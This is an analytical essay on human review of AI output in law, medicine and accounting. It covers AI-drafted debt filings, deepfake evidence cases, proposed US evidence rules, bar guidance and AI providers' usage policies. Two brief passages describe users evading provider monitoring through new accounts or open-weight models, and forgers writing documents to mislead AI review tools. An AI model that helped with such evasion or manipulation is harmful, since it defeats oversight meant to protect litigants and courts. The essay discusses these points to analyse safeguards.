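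Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* disputes how much of the growth in filings AI explains. It points out that filings began rising in 2021, before ChatGPT, as household debt grew, and that the AI detector in Shah and Levy's study had not been tested on legal text. Shah and Levy call their study descriptive and do not claim to have shown that AI caused the increase. The response also objects to treating people without lawyers as the burden while companies file debt claims in bulk. That objection is persuasive when it comes to misuse, since a company that files thousands of unfounded claims can do far more harm than one confused plaintiff.

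### Checks that the user does not control

An opponent in a lawsuit is independent of the user and has a strong reason to check the user's filings. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes *Couvrette*, in which the defendants repeatedly pointed out false authorities in the plaintiffs' briefs and then requested sanctions over them. The court also found that the plaintiffs had falsely certified a word count. But opponents can check filings only if they take part in the case, and 94% of defendants in Los Angeles debt cases do not respond. A company that wants to avoid scrutiny can choose to sue people who are unlikely to contest the case.

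Courts see every filing, but one file at a time and often for only a few minutes. A regulator can compare thousands of claims from the same company and notice that they all lack the same document. But regulators usually act after the harm and have limited staff. *The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo, 2020) describes how regulators increasingly rely on large private firms to inspect other businesses and punish violations. Van Loo considers this a promising tool for regulators that lack resources, but warns that a badly designed system would give those firms power without accountability.

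AI companies could play a similar part. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, prohibits fraud and abusive debt collection in its *Usage Policy*. Its staff monitor use and may warn, restrict or cut off users they suspect of breaking the policy. Anthropic also requires a qualified person to review legal advice to individuals, but monitoring is the more important safeguard against misuse because users do not choose who monitors them.

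A provider can also see the user's request, which a reviewer of the finished document cannot. If a user asks a chatbot to draft 500 complaints and hide the fact that the debts are too old to sue over, the request shows the intent, even though each complaint might look normal. A provider also depends less on any one customer than a small law firm does.

However, the monitoring has large gaps. A provider cannot tell from an ordinary request whether a debt is real. A user who loses an account can switch to a competitor or open another account, which Anthropic forbids but may not always detect. A user can also download an open-weight model, which its developer has published for anyone to run, and use it on a private computer where no provider sees the requests.

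False alarms are another difficulty, because lawyers who defend people accused of fraud have to write about fraud. Suppose one legal account in 1,000 is abusive, and a monitoring system flags 90% of the abusive accounts and 1% of the honest ones. Among 100,000 accounts, it would flag 90 abusive ones and 999 honest ones, so only about 8% of the flagged accounts would be abusive. Someone at the company would have to examine each flagged account before closing it, and that person could be as hurried as any other reviewer. Anthropic's policy doesn't include the number of accounts the company has closed for legal misuse.

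### How much misuse review deters

Review may prevent a good deal of misuse that never reaches a court record. A lawyer tempted to cite a fake case has to consider the chance *p* that somebody will catch it. Misuse is worth the risk, in purely financial terms, only if:

gain × (1 − *p*) > loss × *p*

If a lawyer stands to gain $10,000 and would lose a licence worth $1 million in future earnings, a chance of discovery above about 1% is enough to deter them. The threat of losing a licence is weaker for people about to leave the profession. Pfefferkorn reports that the family lawyer with four AI cases in 30 days had supposedly begun to wind down his practice and surrender his licence. Feldman kept filing false citations after a judge had warned him about the consequences, so some lawyers evidently do not weigh gains against risks in this way.

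An honest colleague makes misuse harder even when there is no penalty for it. A dishonest lawyer who could otherwise act alone has to deceive the colleague, persuade them to join in, or file behind their back. Each of these takes effort and may leave emails or access logs that an investigator can find later. A colleague who refuses may not stop a determined client from hiring someone else, but can stop a lawyer who has no other way to file or who has second thoughts once somebody objects.

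Nobody appears to have measured how much misuse review prevents. Court records include people who were caught, but not those who gave up because a colleague would see the draft. In the experiments with law students, doctors and freelancers, reviewers faced AI mistakes or errors that researchers had planted, and no participant was trying to get a harmful document past them. A closer test would be to pay some participants to slip a false claim past a reviewer who did not know which documents were dishonest, then compare the detection rate with that for ordinary errors.

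Similarly, the data on mass filing show how many claims companies file, but not how many they drafted with AI or how many they knew to be unfounded. A court could learn more by auditing a random sample of debt claims on the day they arrive, requiring each plaintiff to produce the loan documents and say what software drafted the complaint.

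## Forged evidence and reviewers who are deceived

Requiring a debt buyer to produce the loan documents helps only if they are genuine. An honest, competent and unhurried judge, lawyer or claims handler can still approve a false claim because someone else supplied forged evidence. A reviewer can expose an invented court case by searching a database that the forger does not control. But no database lists every genuine phone video, voicemail or lease, and AI can now cheaply make convincing fakes of all three, known as deepfakes.

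### A witness on video

In March 2025, Ariel and Maridol Mendones, who had no lawyer, asked a California court for summary judgment in a housing dispute with the property company Cushman & Wakefield. Summary judgment is a ruling without a trial, so the judge relies on documents and recorded or written testimony instead of hearing witnesses in person. Austin's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* lists nine exhibits that Judge Victoria Kolakowski suspected someone had altered or created with AI.

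Two of them were videos that supposedly showed a witness, Geri Haas, testifying. According to EDRM, the judge noticed that the face lacked expression and the footage looped. She could also compare them with a third video of Haas that looked like a real conversation. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the US Federal Rules of Evidence, quotes her order. The accent, gestures and word choice differed between the videos, and in the suspect ones the mouth did not match the speech. In a photograph supposedly from a doorbell camera, a man appeared in colour against a black-and-white background.

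At a hearing on June 12, Maridol Mendones said some of the witnesses in the suspect exhibits were dead or she could not contact them, so nobody could ask them whether they had made the recordings. In July the judge ordered the plaintiffs to answer questions about the exhibits and submit declarations.

The judge also checked the metadata, which records how and when a device created a file. eDiscovery Today quotes her finding that, if the metadata was accurate, one video came from an iPhone 6 Plus running a 2010s operating system. Mendones's explanation depended on Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features that required a much newer phone. The metadata therefore contradicted her explanation, though it did not prove that the video was fake.

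On September 9, Kolakowski dismissed the case permanently. She considered a fine too light and a referral for prosecution too severe, according to PilieroMazza's *Artificial Intelligence or Artificial Interference*. In November, she refused to reconsider.

The review worked here partly because the videos were crude. Daniel Capra, the law professor who advises the committee as its reporter, called the forgery "one of the worst deepfakes ever". Kolakowski remained suspicious of other exhibits but wrote that she lacked the time, funding and technical expertise to determine whether they were genuine.

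### How well people spot a fake

Most people cannot spot a fake, as Kolakowski did, when it is better made. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, classified 28 images, videos, audio clips and passages of text as authentic or AI-generated. Their overall accuracy was slightly below chance, a statistically significant difference. It was at chance for images and audio and below chance for video and text.

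Legal training made no difference, and participants were most confident about the type of material they judged least accurately. They tended to accept fake images and audio as real and to dismiss real video and text as fake. People can do worse than chance if they rely on misleading signs, for example by mistaking an awkward pause in a real video for a glitch.

The participants knew some items were fake and had only the items themselves to judge by. A judge in an ordinary case expects most evidence to be genuine, so would probably accept more fakes than the participants did and dismiss less real evidence. But a judge can also ask for the original file and hear from the person who made it.

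*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) reports a separate experiment in which 1,054 people similarly could not reliably distinguish news articles by six language models from articles by people. A forged lease or medical report might be easier to catch, because it contains names, dates and account numbers that a reviewer can check elsewhere.

Software does not yet detect fakes reliably. The committee's papers describe a test by NewsGuard, a company that tracks false information, using videos from OpenAI's Sora with the visible watermarks removed. Grok failed to identify them as AI-generated 95% of the time, ChatGPT 92.5% and Gemini 78%. Specialised detectors do better in the laboratory, but their accuracy drops on compressed or reposted files and on fakes made with methods they were not trained on. A score such as "86% likely to be fake" may also reflect ordinary compression rather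 than forgery.

Some people in the industry doubt that detection will catch up. At a panel the committee held in October 2026, Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, said she did not believe there would be a scientific method for detecting AI images in the future (Brinsa, 2026, *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*).

### Checking where an item came from

A forger controls everything in a forged video, so a reviewer who studies it more closely sees only what the forger chose to show. Familiar details are also weak evidence, because a forger can start with a real photograph of the right room. It is much harder to forge all the other records that a genuine recording would leave behind.

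The difference can be expressed in odds:

odds of a fake after a check = odds before × (chance that a fake shows the warning sign ÷ chance that a genuine item shows it)

A reviewer who does no better than chance is as likely to say "it looks fake" about a genuine item as about a forged one, so that judgment doesn't change the probability that the item is forged. As an invented example, suppose that one recording in 100 is fake, and that the original file is missing for 60% of the fakes but only 5% of the genuine recordings. A missing original then raises the chance that a recording is fake from 1% to about 11%. A second, unrelated sign that is 20 times as common among fakes would raise it to about 71%. Several modest checks of an item's history can therefore be more useful than a long look at the item.

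The forensic examiner Lars Daniel, whose article Capra included in the committee's papers, considers the original device the best place to look. A genuine photograph sits among thousands of others on a phone, with matching file names, times and locations. If a client has only a screenshot of a threatening message, and the phone's message database, notifications and backups contain no trace of the message, someone probably faked it. But this check can fail if the forger displays a fake image on a monitor and photographs it with the phone, because the phone will record a genuine new photograph.

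Metadata is quicker to examine but easier to alter, and many messaging apps remove it. A newer standard, C2PA, attaches a cryptographically signed record of which device took a picture and what edits followed. Leica, Nikon, Sony and Canon have joined this or related efforts. But most photographs submitted as evidence still have no such record, so reviewers can infer little from its absence about whether a photograph is genuine.

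Witnesses can explain who made a recording, when and why, and the other side can test their answers in cross-examination. A witness who only recognises a voice is less useful. In *Burnley v. Valentin* (2026), a federal court in Virginia accepted an audio recording because a witness knew the defendant's voice, although the defendant called it a deepfake. Capra objected that a good deepfake fools people who know the voice.

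Cross-examination also requires an opponent who is present. Scott Schlegel, an appeals judge in Louisiana, worries that someone could clone a spouse's voice, fake a threatening recording and use it to get a restraining order. Judges often decide such urgent requests before the other spouse can respond. Insurers face a similar difficulty, since a claims handler may have only the photographs the claimant sent. Daniel reports that AI-generated pictures of damage have passed insurers' initial review.

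A forger can also write a document to mislead an AI tool that helps the reviewer, so the tool's approval is not independent confirmation.

### When a client's evidence looks doubtful

A lawyer is often the first person outside the client's circle to see the evidence. Most US states base their professional rules on the American Bar Association's model rules. Model Rule 3.3 makes the lawyer's duty depend on how much the lawyer knows:

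| The lawyer's position | What the rule requires or allows |
|---|---|
| Knows that the evidence is false | Must not offer it |
| Reasonably believes that it is false, but does not know | May refuse to offer it, unless it is a criminal defendant's own testimony |
| Learns that important evidence already offered was false | Must take reasonable steps to correct it, including telling the court if necessary |

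A lawyer's duty to correct false evidence overrides the duty to keep a client's secrets. The lawyer first urges the client to withdraw or correct the evidence, and tells the court if that fails.

The rule is weakest when a lawyer only has doubts, because it requires actual knowledge. A court can, however, infer knowledge from the circumstances. Under the official comment, lawyers should resolve doubts in the client's favour but not ignore an obvious falsehood. Good deepfakes are rarely obvious, so a lawyer who asks no questions may never know enough to break the rule. The separate duty to make a reasonable inquiry before signing a filing partly addresses this problem. According to the committee's papers, some people have suggested a stricter ethical duty on lawyers not to offer deepfakes.

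If a client emails a screenshot of a threat, a careful lawyer would ask to see the conversation on the phone itself, tell the client not to delete anything, and find out who else received the message. If the case depended on the message, the lawyer would also hire an examiner. These steps also protect an honest client, because the opponent may later call the message a fake.

### Real evidence called fake

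As deepfakes become better known, people can more easily dismiss genuine recordings as fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the liar's dividend. In an Iowa sex abuse prosecution, *State v. Amyda* (2026), the defendant said that a video of the act might be a deepfake but pointed to no evidence. The appeals court upheld the decision to admit the video, but he had still been able to suggest to the jury that it was fake.

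Even a weak claim that evidence was forged can take a lot of work to answer. In *DeMissie v. Ford* (2026), a man suing over a fight with casino security in Las Vegas said that someone had inserted speech into the footage. His evidence was a 2.44-second jolt in the video. The police supplied a sworn statement, the casino's owner supplied a forensic report, and the judge watched the footage before rejecting the claim.

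New York's highest court reached a more worrying result in *Matter of M.S.* (2026), a family court case about videos that appeared to show an adult sexually abusing a child. The court held, four to three, that nobody had properly authenticated the videos. The majority noted that a person who had held the videos was skilled with technology, and that real furniture in the picture proved little. The dissenting judges objected that there was no evidence of forgery, and feared that anyone could now get a video excluded by suggesting it might be a deepfake. The majority was right about the furniture, but if the videos were real, the court excluded important evidence that a child needed protection.

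In *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, the lawyer Kyla Lee (2026) explains that the council tells judges not to accept a claim that evidence is fake just because deepfake technology exists, but also not to dismiss such claims without considering them. In *R. v. Medow* (2025), an Ontario court accepted that deepfakes are improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police camera footage.

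### Two proposed federal rules

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has been working on two proposals. Proposed Rule 707 covers output that everyone knows came from AI. For example, a technician might print out a match from a facial recognition program without knowing how the program works. If an expert gave the same opinion, Rule 702 would require proof that it rested on enough data and reliable methods. Rule 702 does not clearly apply to the technician's printout, so a party could avoid these requirements by leaving the expert out.

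Rule 707 would apply the same tests to the printout. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules set out a revised draft in a May 2026 report. The draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its result, but in exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation studies. The party offering the printout would also have to notify the other side.

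The committee had published an earlier version in August 2025 and received 59 written comments. Three supported it without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Some opponents said there was no problem to solve yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union said courts were already seeing such evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Others feared that the rule would encourage parties to do without an expert, but the revised draft makes that harder. In May 2026 the committee decided to consult specialists before publishing the new version. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that the rule was then more than three years from taking effect.

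Draft Rule 901(c) deals with deepfakes. At present, a party need only offer enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that an item is genuine, and a witness who recognises the people in a video may be enough. The draft would add two steps:

1. A party who says that generative AI fabricated an item must present enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication.
2. If the party does so, the judge may admit the item only if its proponent shows that it is more likely than not authentic.

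The first step is meant to stop baseless claims like the one in the Iowa case, and the second to keep good forgeries from the jury. The committee's chair, Judge Jesse Furman, suggested that a defendant might meet the first step with a sworn statement that he was not the person in the video. If so, almost anyone could force the other side to prove authenticity. If courts ask for much more, the victim of a skilful forgery may be unable to meet it because the forger has the phone. A Justice Department lawyer asked how anyone could meet the test if deepfakes are undetectable. Capra replied that an item's origin can reveal that it is fake, and he later proposed a list of eight warning signs. Brinsa points out that at most two concern what a person can see or hear in the item.

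Capra also argues that judges will learn to identify deepfakes better than jurors because they see more cases. The experiment with 1,783 adults casts some doubt on this, since legal training did not help. But a judge applying the draft rule would have metadata, devices and testimony to consider, which the participants did not. The researchers who ran the experiment favour a similar approach, in which a specific reason to suspect AI would be enough to make the proponent prove authenticity.

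Opponents say that courts have always dealt with forgeries, that offering fake evidence is already a crime, and that a new rule might encourage more challenges. They also cite a survey in which only 15 of 931 federal judges had encountered a claim that evidence was a deepfake. But the survey counted challenges, and a successful forgery doesn't prompt one. One judge who responded described a person whom prosecutors had charged because of fabricated recordings. According to Brinsa, a confidential informant in Texas had supplied the recordings, and the truth came out in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established whether the informant used AI.

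The deepfake rule is still a working draft. The committee did not publish it in the summer of 2026, which would have allowed it to take effect in December 2028 at the earliest, so it will probably not take effect until late 2029 or later. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole AI project. Ontario may act sooner. Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, reports that its Civil Rules Committee has drafted rules on both AI-generated evidence and deepfakes and expected to release the text in November.

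## What professional bodies and AI companies require

The proposed evidence rules concern AI material that has already reached a judge. Professional bodies and AI companies want someone to check AI output earlier, before a lawyer files a brief, a doctor treats a patient or an insurer refuses a claim. Their rules deal mostly with honest errors, and they give more detail about who must review the output than about how well that person must review it.

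### Formal Opinion 512

In July 2024 the ethics committee of the American Bar Association (ABA) published Formal Opinion 512, which applies lawyers' existing duties, such as competence, supervision and honesty towards courts, to generative AI. The opinion creates no new duties and is only advisory, but state bars draw on it.

To be competent, a lawyer needs a reasonable understanding of the "capabilities and limitations" of any AI tool they use. They do not have to become an expert and can rely on someone else's expertise, but they may not let the tool make decisions that require professional judgment. They must also verify its output, and how much verification is enough depends on the tool and the task.

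A lawyer may sometimes check an AI tool's output less thoroughly. For example, a lawyer who needs summaries of many long contracts could check a sample against the contracts and, if the sample is accurate, rely on the tool for the rest. Less review may also be enough for a tool made for legal practice or for a discrete task such as generating ideas, especially if the lawyer's past experience gives "a reasonable basis for relying on its results".

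This flexibility largely ends when a document goes to court. Before filing, lawyers must review the AI's analysis and citations and correct any errors, including misleading arguments and a failure to cite controlling authority. The duty therefore covers omissions, but the opinion does not explain how a lawyer would find them by reading only the draft.

National Law Review's *American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI Guidance* (2026) objects to the allowance for past experience, which Mississippi's bar copied word for word. The article points out that the ABA itself calls AI tools "a rapidly moving target", so a lawyer's experience last week may not predict how a tool performs today. It also criticises the contract example for ignoring how important the contracts are, whether the sample resembles the rest, and whether the software has changed since the test.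 The criticism is more convincing for memos and contract reviews, where lawyers may check less, than for court filings, where they must review the citations whatever their experience.

Small tests also reveal little about rare errors. Suppose a lawyer checks 30 of 1,000 contract summaries and finds no faults. If a share *r* of the summaries is faulty, then:

chance of finding no faults in 30 ≈ (1 − *r*)³⁰

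That chance stays above 5% until *r* reaches about 9%, so roughly 90 of the 1,000 summaries could still be faulty. Similarly, a lawyer who has looked up 100 of a tool's citations without finding a fake can be fairly confident only that it invents fewer than 3%. At 3%, a brief with 40 citations would have a 70% chance of containing a fake. Not having noticed any fakes is no evidence that the tool is reliable if the lawyer has never looked up its citations.

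Partners and other managers must set clear policies on AI, train their lawyers and staff, and make reasonable efforts to see that they comply. The model rule on supervising non-lawyers can also cover software, since the ABA changed its title in 2012 from "assistants" to "assistance". These duties are hardest for small practices. Walter (2026), in *AI policy your bar association wrote is for BigLaw*, considers bar guidance generally sound but says it assumes resources that most practices lack. In a large firm, a committee can write the policy while security staff review the vendor's contract, but a solo practitioner has to do both and also check their own work.

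Opinion 512 mainly addresses error. The conduct rules it applies already forbid lying to a court, so a lawyer who knowingly cites a fake case breaks them with or without AI. But the opinion's main safeguard is that lawyers check the output of the tools they use, which does not stop a dishonest lawyer. The committee cited the study by Magesh and colleagues of hallucinations in legal research tools, but gave no comparable figure for how many of these errors lawyers catch.

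### State bars after 2024

The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) are longer and more detailed, at 96 pages. The association's House of Delegates approved them on October 31. One guideline covers verifying AI-assisted work and another covers accuracy in court submissions. Separate guidelines cover firm managers, supervising lawyers, subordinate lawyers, and the supervision of vendors and automated systems. Dividing responsibility this way could help in a case like *Johnson v. Dunn*, in which two of the lawyers relied on a colleague's work without checking it.

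Katz (2026), in *Guidelines on artificial intelligence issued for lawyers*, reports that the association wants to keep legal decisions "in human hands" and to reduce bias. Keeping a person in charge does not necessarily make decisions more accurate, as the experiments on biased hiring advice showed.

Law360's *NY State Bar Says Attys Can't Bill Time Saved By AI* reports that the guidelines also bar lawyers from charging clients for time that AI saved or for time spent learning a new tool. Lawyers may charge for checking the output, according to Captain Compliance's *New York Bar Tells Lawyers* (2026). Those who bill by the hour therefore have no financial reason to skip the check, but those who charge a fixed fee still do, because every extra hour of review reduces their profit.

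New York's guidelines have a section on agentic AI, systems that pursue a goal through several steps with limited supervision. Such a system could email a client or an opponent before anyone reviews the message. Florida's bar is considering a stricter approach. *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* (Robert, 2026) describes a draft opinion under which AI agents should never question witnesses in depositions, negotiate claims, or do anything else that calls for a lawyer's own judgment. A lawyer could not satisfy this rule by approving the agent's work afterwards. A committee was due to vote on the draft in December 2026, with a final vote likely in the spring.

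California may change its conduct rules as well as its guidance on AI. In May 2026, staff at the State Bar of California proposed updated guidance that covers agentic AI, after the state's Supreme Court asked the bar to consider the subject. Wilson Elser's *California State Bar Issues 2026 Ethics Guidance on AI Use* (2026) summarises the new guidance as allowing AI to assist lawyers but not to displace their duties. A bar committee has also released draft amendments to the conduct rules, which are harder to revise than guidance but which lawyers can be disciplined for breaking.

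### Solicitors and barristers in England

The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) regulates solicitors and law firms in England and Wales. Its codes require firms to have an effective system for supervising clients' matters, and solicitors are accountable for the work of people they supervise. Solicitors must also not mislead the court, a duty that covers deliberate misuse of AI as well as errors. Firms have to work out for themselves what these duties mean for checking AI output.

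In May 2025 the SRA announced that it had authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help businesses recover small unpaid debts. The SRA first sought assurances about quality checks and client confidentiality, and named solicitors remain accountable for the firm's work. The system cannot propose case law, so the firm does not have to rely on a reviewer to notice invented cases. The system also needs the client's approval for each step, but this does not protect against misuse, because a creditor making a false claim would approve the steps.

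The Law Society advises solicitors to check AI output carefully and provides a checklist for firms considering an AI tool. The Bar Council, which represents barristers, published guidance in January 2024 and updated it in November 2025. It sees nothing inherently improper in using reliable AI tools, but tells barristers to verify the output and keep proper procedures for doing so. It also warns that a chatbot's fluent, human-sounding answers can lead them to trust it too much. Both bodies are mainly concerned with error. Court cases about invented citations are evidence of that danger, but they don't show how well the advice works.

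In June 2025, after dealing with two cases of false citations, the High Court in London said that existing guidance was not enough on its own and told the leaders of the profession to do more to make sure lawyers followed it.

### Medicine and accounting

The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards that license American doctors, described a similar duty for doctors in its April 2024 recommendations on AI. It holds doctors responsible for how they respond to AI advice. They should be able to explain why they followed a recommendation, and should document their reasons if they depart from one. The duty therefore covers both kinds of mistake a reviewer can make, accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice.

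Lawyers seldom have to explain why they ignored a chatbot. The medical approach fits the experiments better, because reviewers in those studies both accepted wrong AI answers and rejected correct ones. But if disagreeing with the AI takes more paperwork than agreeing, a busy doctor may be inclined to agree. Like the legal guidance, the medical recommendations address errors and do not establish how many wrong suggestions doctors would catch by following them.

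The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants writes a code that professional bodies in many countries adopt or adapt. Revisions that took effect in December 2024 list what an accountant should consider before relying on a technology's output, including whether someone has tested the technology for that purpose, whether the accountant can understand and explain it, and, as in Opinion 512, past experience with it. The code also lists automation bias, anchoring and confirmation bias as risks to an accountant's judgment, while most legal guidance has less on why a careful person might miss an error.

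Accountants' rules also cover misuse by clients and employers more fully. The code forbids accountants to be knowingly associated with information they believe is materially false or misleading. It requires them to assess whether a financial interest or pressure from others threatens their objectivity, and to respond if they find that a client has broken the law.

The rules have improved, but they have not led to much better evidence on how well human review works. The Financial Reporting Council, Britain's audit regulator, reported in June 2025 that the country's six largest audit firms did not formally monitor how automated tools affected the quality of their audits.

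### Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms

AI companies set their own conditions for using their models. Anthropic requires a qualified person to "meaningfully review" AI recommendations in 11 high-risk areas, including legal and medical advice, credit, insurance, hiring and public benefits. The reviewer needs training or experience in the field, any licence the law requires, and the authority to change the recommendation. The review must happen before the advice reaches an individual or anyone carries out the decision. The person affected must also be told clearly that AI was involved.

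The policy excludes general legal information, internal research and drafting that is not the final recommendation, and cases where the model applies a fixed rule without exercising judgment. A lawyer therefore has to review only the resulting advice, not every research note, to comply with Anthropic's terms. The exclusion for fixed rules is more troubling because it might cover systems like Cigna's PxDx, which compared diagnosis codes with a list. A similar system that used Claude only to apply the list might not need a reviewer under these terms, though state law could still require one.

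Some favourable decisions also need no prior review, where the law permits. An insurer can use the model to pay a claim or approve care that a clinician has ordered, and an agency can use it to grant a benefit, but partial approvals do not qualify. This exemption spares approved applicants a delay, and an insurer that wrongly pays a claim bears most of the cost itself. However, it offers little protection against misuse by applicants. If a claimant sends AI-generated pictures of a damaged car and the insurer pays automatically, no employee would have a chance to ask for the original photographs.

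OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective November 20, prohibit the "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". These areas include legal and medical matters, employment, insurance, credit and migration. A year earlier, the policies covered only high-stakes "decisions". The new wording also covers transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect a person's rights or safety, which suits agents that can act as well as advise. OpenAI's *Using Operator in line with our policies* also forbids using ChatGPT's agent to make automated decisions in sensitive areas without human involvement.

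| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who must review | A qualified person, with a licence if the law requires one | A human, with no stated qualifications |
| Authority to change the result | Required | Not mentioned |
| Telling the person affected | Required | Not mentioned |
| Favourable decisions | Some need no prior review | No exemption |

OpenAI also requires people who build or offer AI tools that give others tailored advice requiring a licence to involve a licensed professional appropriately. The October 2025 wording, which Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* quotes, barred the "provision" of such advice without a professional and did not single out the makers of tools. Under the current wording, a tenant who asks ChatGPT about their own eviction does not appear to need a lawyer's review. If the tenant then files a document that ChatGPT drafted, the tenant is its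 only human reviewer.

The two companies' rules would apply differently to the debt collection firm that files 300 AI-drafted lawsuits a day. A lawsuit is a submission that materially affects the debtor's rights, so OpenAI would probably require human review. But a lawyer who spent 20 seconds on each lawsuit could argue that she had reviewed it. Anthropic's stricter standard would rule out such a quick review, though it may not apply here. Anthropic's list of high-risk uses includes starting an eviction or foreclosure, but a company's lawsuit over credit card debt does not clearly fall under any heading.

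Both companies address misuse through separate prohibitions. Anthropic bans fraud and falsified documents, and OpenAI bans deceit, fraud and impersonation. Neither cites evidence that the reviews it requires catch errors. The companies would also struggle to enforce the review requirements, because a provider usually cannot see what a lawyer did after copying a draft into another program. The requirements may still help settle who is responsible. Under Anthropic's terms, the qualified person is responsible for the accuracy of what they deliver.

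### Williams's criticism

Professional bodies thus require review without knowing how well it works. Williams argues that New York's legal institutions have substituted process for evidence. He says their rules in effect demand "appropriate reliance", which means accepting an AI tool's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Researchers can measure this with two rates, the share of correct output that people accept and the detection rate. Opinion 512 advises lawyers to adjust how much they check to the tool and task, and to do that they need to know how both rates vary across tools and tasks.

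New York's state bar association adopted a report on AI and access to justice in January, according to *New Guidelines for Using AI To Aid Civil Legal Service Organizations* (Melnitsky, 2026). The report advises legal aid groups to define measures of success that include error rates. Williams found that the committee behind the state's ethics guidelines had acknowledged the lack of independent studies and benchmarks. The committee doubted that lawyers could supervise a tool they did not understand, but still told them to vet tools for reliability.

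Williams identifies several substitutes for the missing evidence. Written policies direct lawyers to verify output but do not specify how much checking a given task needs. Firms run pilot tests on whatever documents they have and do not share the results. Training courses urge lawyers to learn a tool's limits, and ethics opinions suggest consulting specialists, but neither teachers nor specialists have a settled body of research to draw on. Even official approval can mislead, because when the technology division of New York's courts approves a tool for court staff, it judges whether the tool is technologically safe, not whether it suits a particular legal task.

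He also objects that the work falls on people who are poorly equipped to do it. A legal aid clinic would have to check roughly 1,500 outputs to measure an error rate of about 1% to within half a percentage point. At six minutes each, that would take 150 hours, and the result would apply only to one task and one version of the tool. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York judge had to improvise a test after an expert witness used Microsoft's Copilot to check a financial calculation. The judge put the same question to Copilot on several court computers and received slightly different answers.

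Under their internal policy, the New York courts consider general-purpose chatbots unsuitable for legal writing and research because they may invent citations. Yet the New York State Unified Court System (2026) lets lawyers use AI to prepare filings if they carefully review the result. The difference makes sense only if lawyers' review is good enough to make up for the tools' faults, and nobody has measured whether it is.

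### The case for general duties

Defenders of the current approach reply that general duties last longer than facts about particular tools. The New York City Bar Association kept its 2024 opinion general because AI was changing quickly. It followed California in setting out general guidelines in a chart (Black, 2024, *Legal ethics in the AI era*). ChatGPT's rate of false citations fell sharply and then rose again in later versions, so a rule based on any one figure would soon have been wrong.

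This is a good reason to keep numbers out of conduct rules, but somebody still needs to measure and publish them. Warren (2025), in *When Ethics Opinions Play Catch-Up*, calls the city bar's opinion careful and comprehensive but "a bit too comfortable with ambiguity", and says lawyers need guidance they can act on. A committee of the same association now wants the ABA's model rules to include a national framework for AI, according to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*.

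Another reply is that lawyers were responsible for their work long before AI existed, and partners signed briefs by junior lawyers whose error rates nobody had measured. *AI and the Courts* (Lebovits, 2026) compares generative AI with online legal research, which also had many critics when it was new. But a partner can get to know a junior lawyer's weaknesses over several years, and the junior can learn from correction, whereas an AI tool may change with an update that its users do not notice.

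Lawyers also sometimes trusted their own checks too much before AI. The team that Blair and Maron studied in 1985 greatly overestimated how many of the relevant documents it had found. Document review improved after researchers began measuring it, and Williams notes that US courts have accepted software for the task for more than a decade because of such measurements. He acknowledges that briefs are much harder to test.

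Williams somewhat overstates the lack of evidence. The Los Angeles experiment on default judgments measured how many defects law students caught with and without AI, although it covered only one task and did not test practising lawyers. His criticism is also weaker for citations than for other work. A lawyer can follow a rule to look up every case without knowing how often the tool invents cases. Williams also agrees that citation checking is a well-defined task with adequate software.

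The criticism is strongest where the rules let lawyers check less. Yuvaraj argues that verification cancels out the time AI saves. Opinion 512's flexible standard could in principle avoid this by letting lawyers concentrate on the riskiest output. But without reliable error rates for each task, they have to guess which output that is. They can either check everything and lose much of the time saved, or check less and accept a risk they cannot estimate.

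## What courts require and how they punish failed review

Opinion 512 lets lawyers check some AI output lightly, but not the citations they file in court. Courts can enforce the duty to check citations directly, because someone has to sign each filing. In US federal civil cases, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure defines what the signature means.

### What a signature certifies

A lawyer or self-represented litigant who signs or files a document, or later relies on it, certifies four things:

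1. They are not filing it for an improper purpose, such as delay or harassment.
2. Existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports the legal claims.
3. Evidence supports the factual claims, or probably will after further investigation.
4. Any denials of the other side's facts have a similar basis.

The signer guarantees only that they believe all this is correct, after an inquiry that was reasonable under the circumstances. Judges ask what a reasonable lawyer would have done, so a sincere belief is not enough. The official notes to a 1983 amendment list circumstances that may matter, including how much time the signer had and whether they relied on another lawyer.

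For citations, courts have set a clearer minimum. In *Park v. Kim* (2024), a federal appeals court held that lawyers must at least read the authorities they rely on, which also confirms that those authorities exist. *Harboring No Hallucinations* (Rodriguez, 2026) proposes that the committee that drafts the rule state this duty officially. Lawyers would have to confirm that each authority exists and supports the point it is cited for. They would also have to review any AI-written argument for logic, clarity and merit, though these checks could still fail to reveal that the leading case is missing.

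Federal courts disagree about whether carelessness is enough for a sanction. Since 1993, an opponent seeking sanctions under Rule 11 has had to give the other side 21 days to withdraw or correct the document. A lawyer gets no such chance when a judge starts the process, so the appeals court covering New York requires bad faith in those cases. Most other federal appeals courts apply the reasonable-lawyer test, while three require conduct close to contempt of court. Judges start most of the proceedings over false AI citations, so this disagreement affects most of them. In *United States v. Cohen* (2024), Donald Trump's former lawyer Michael Cohen got fake cases from Google's chatbot and passed them to his own lawyer, who filed them. Judge Jesse Furman found no bad faith and imposed no sanction.

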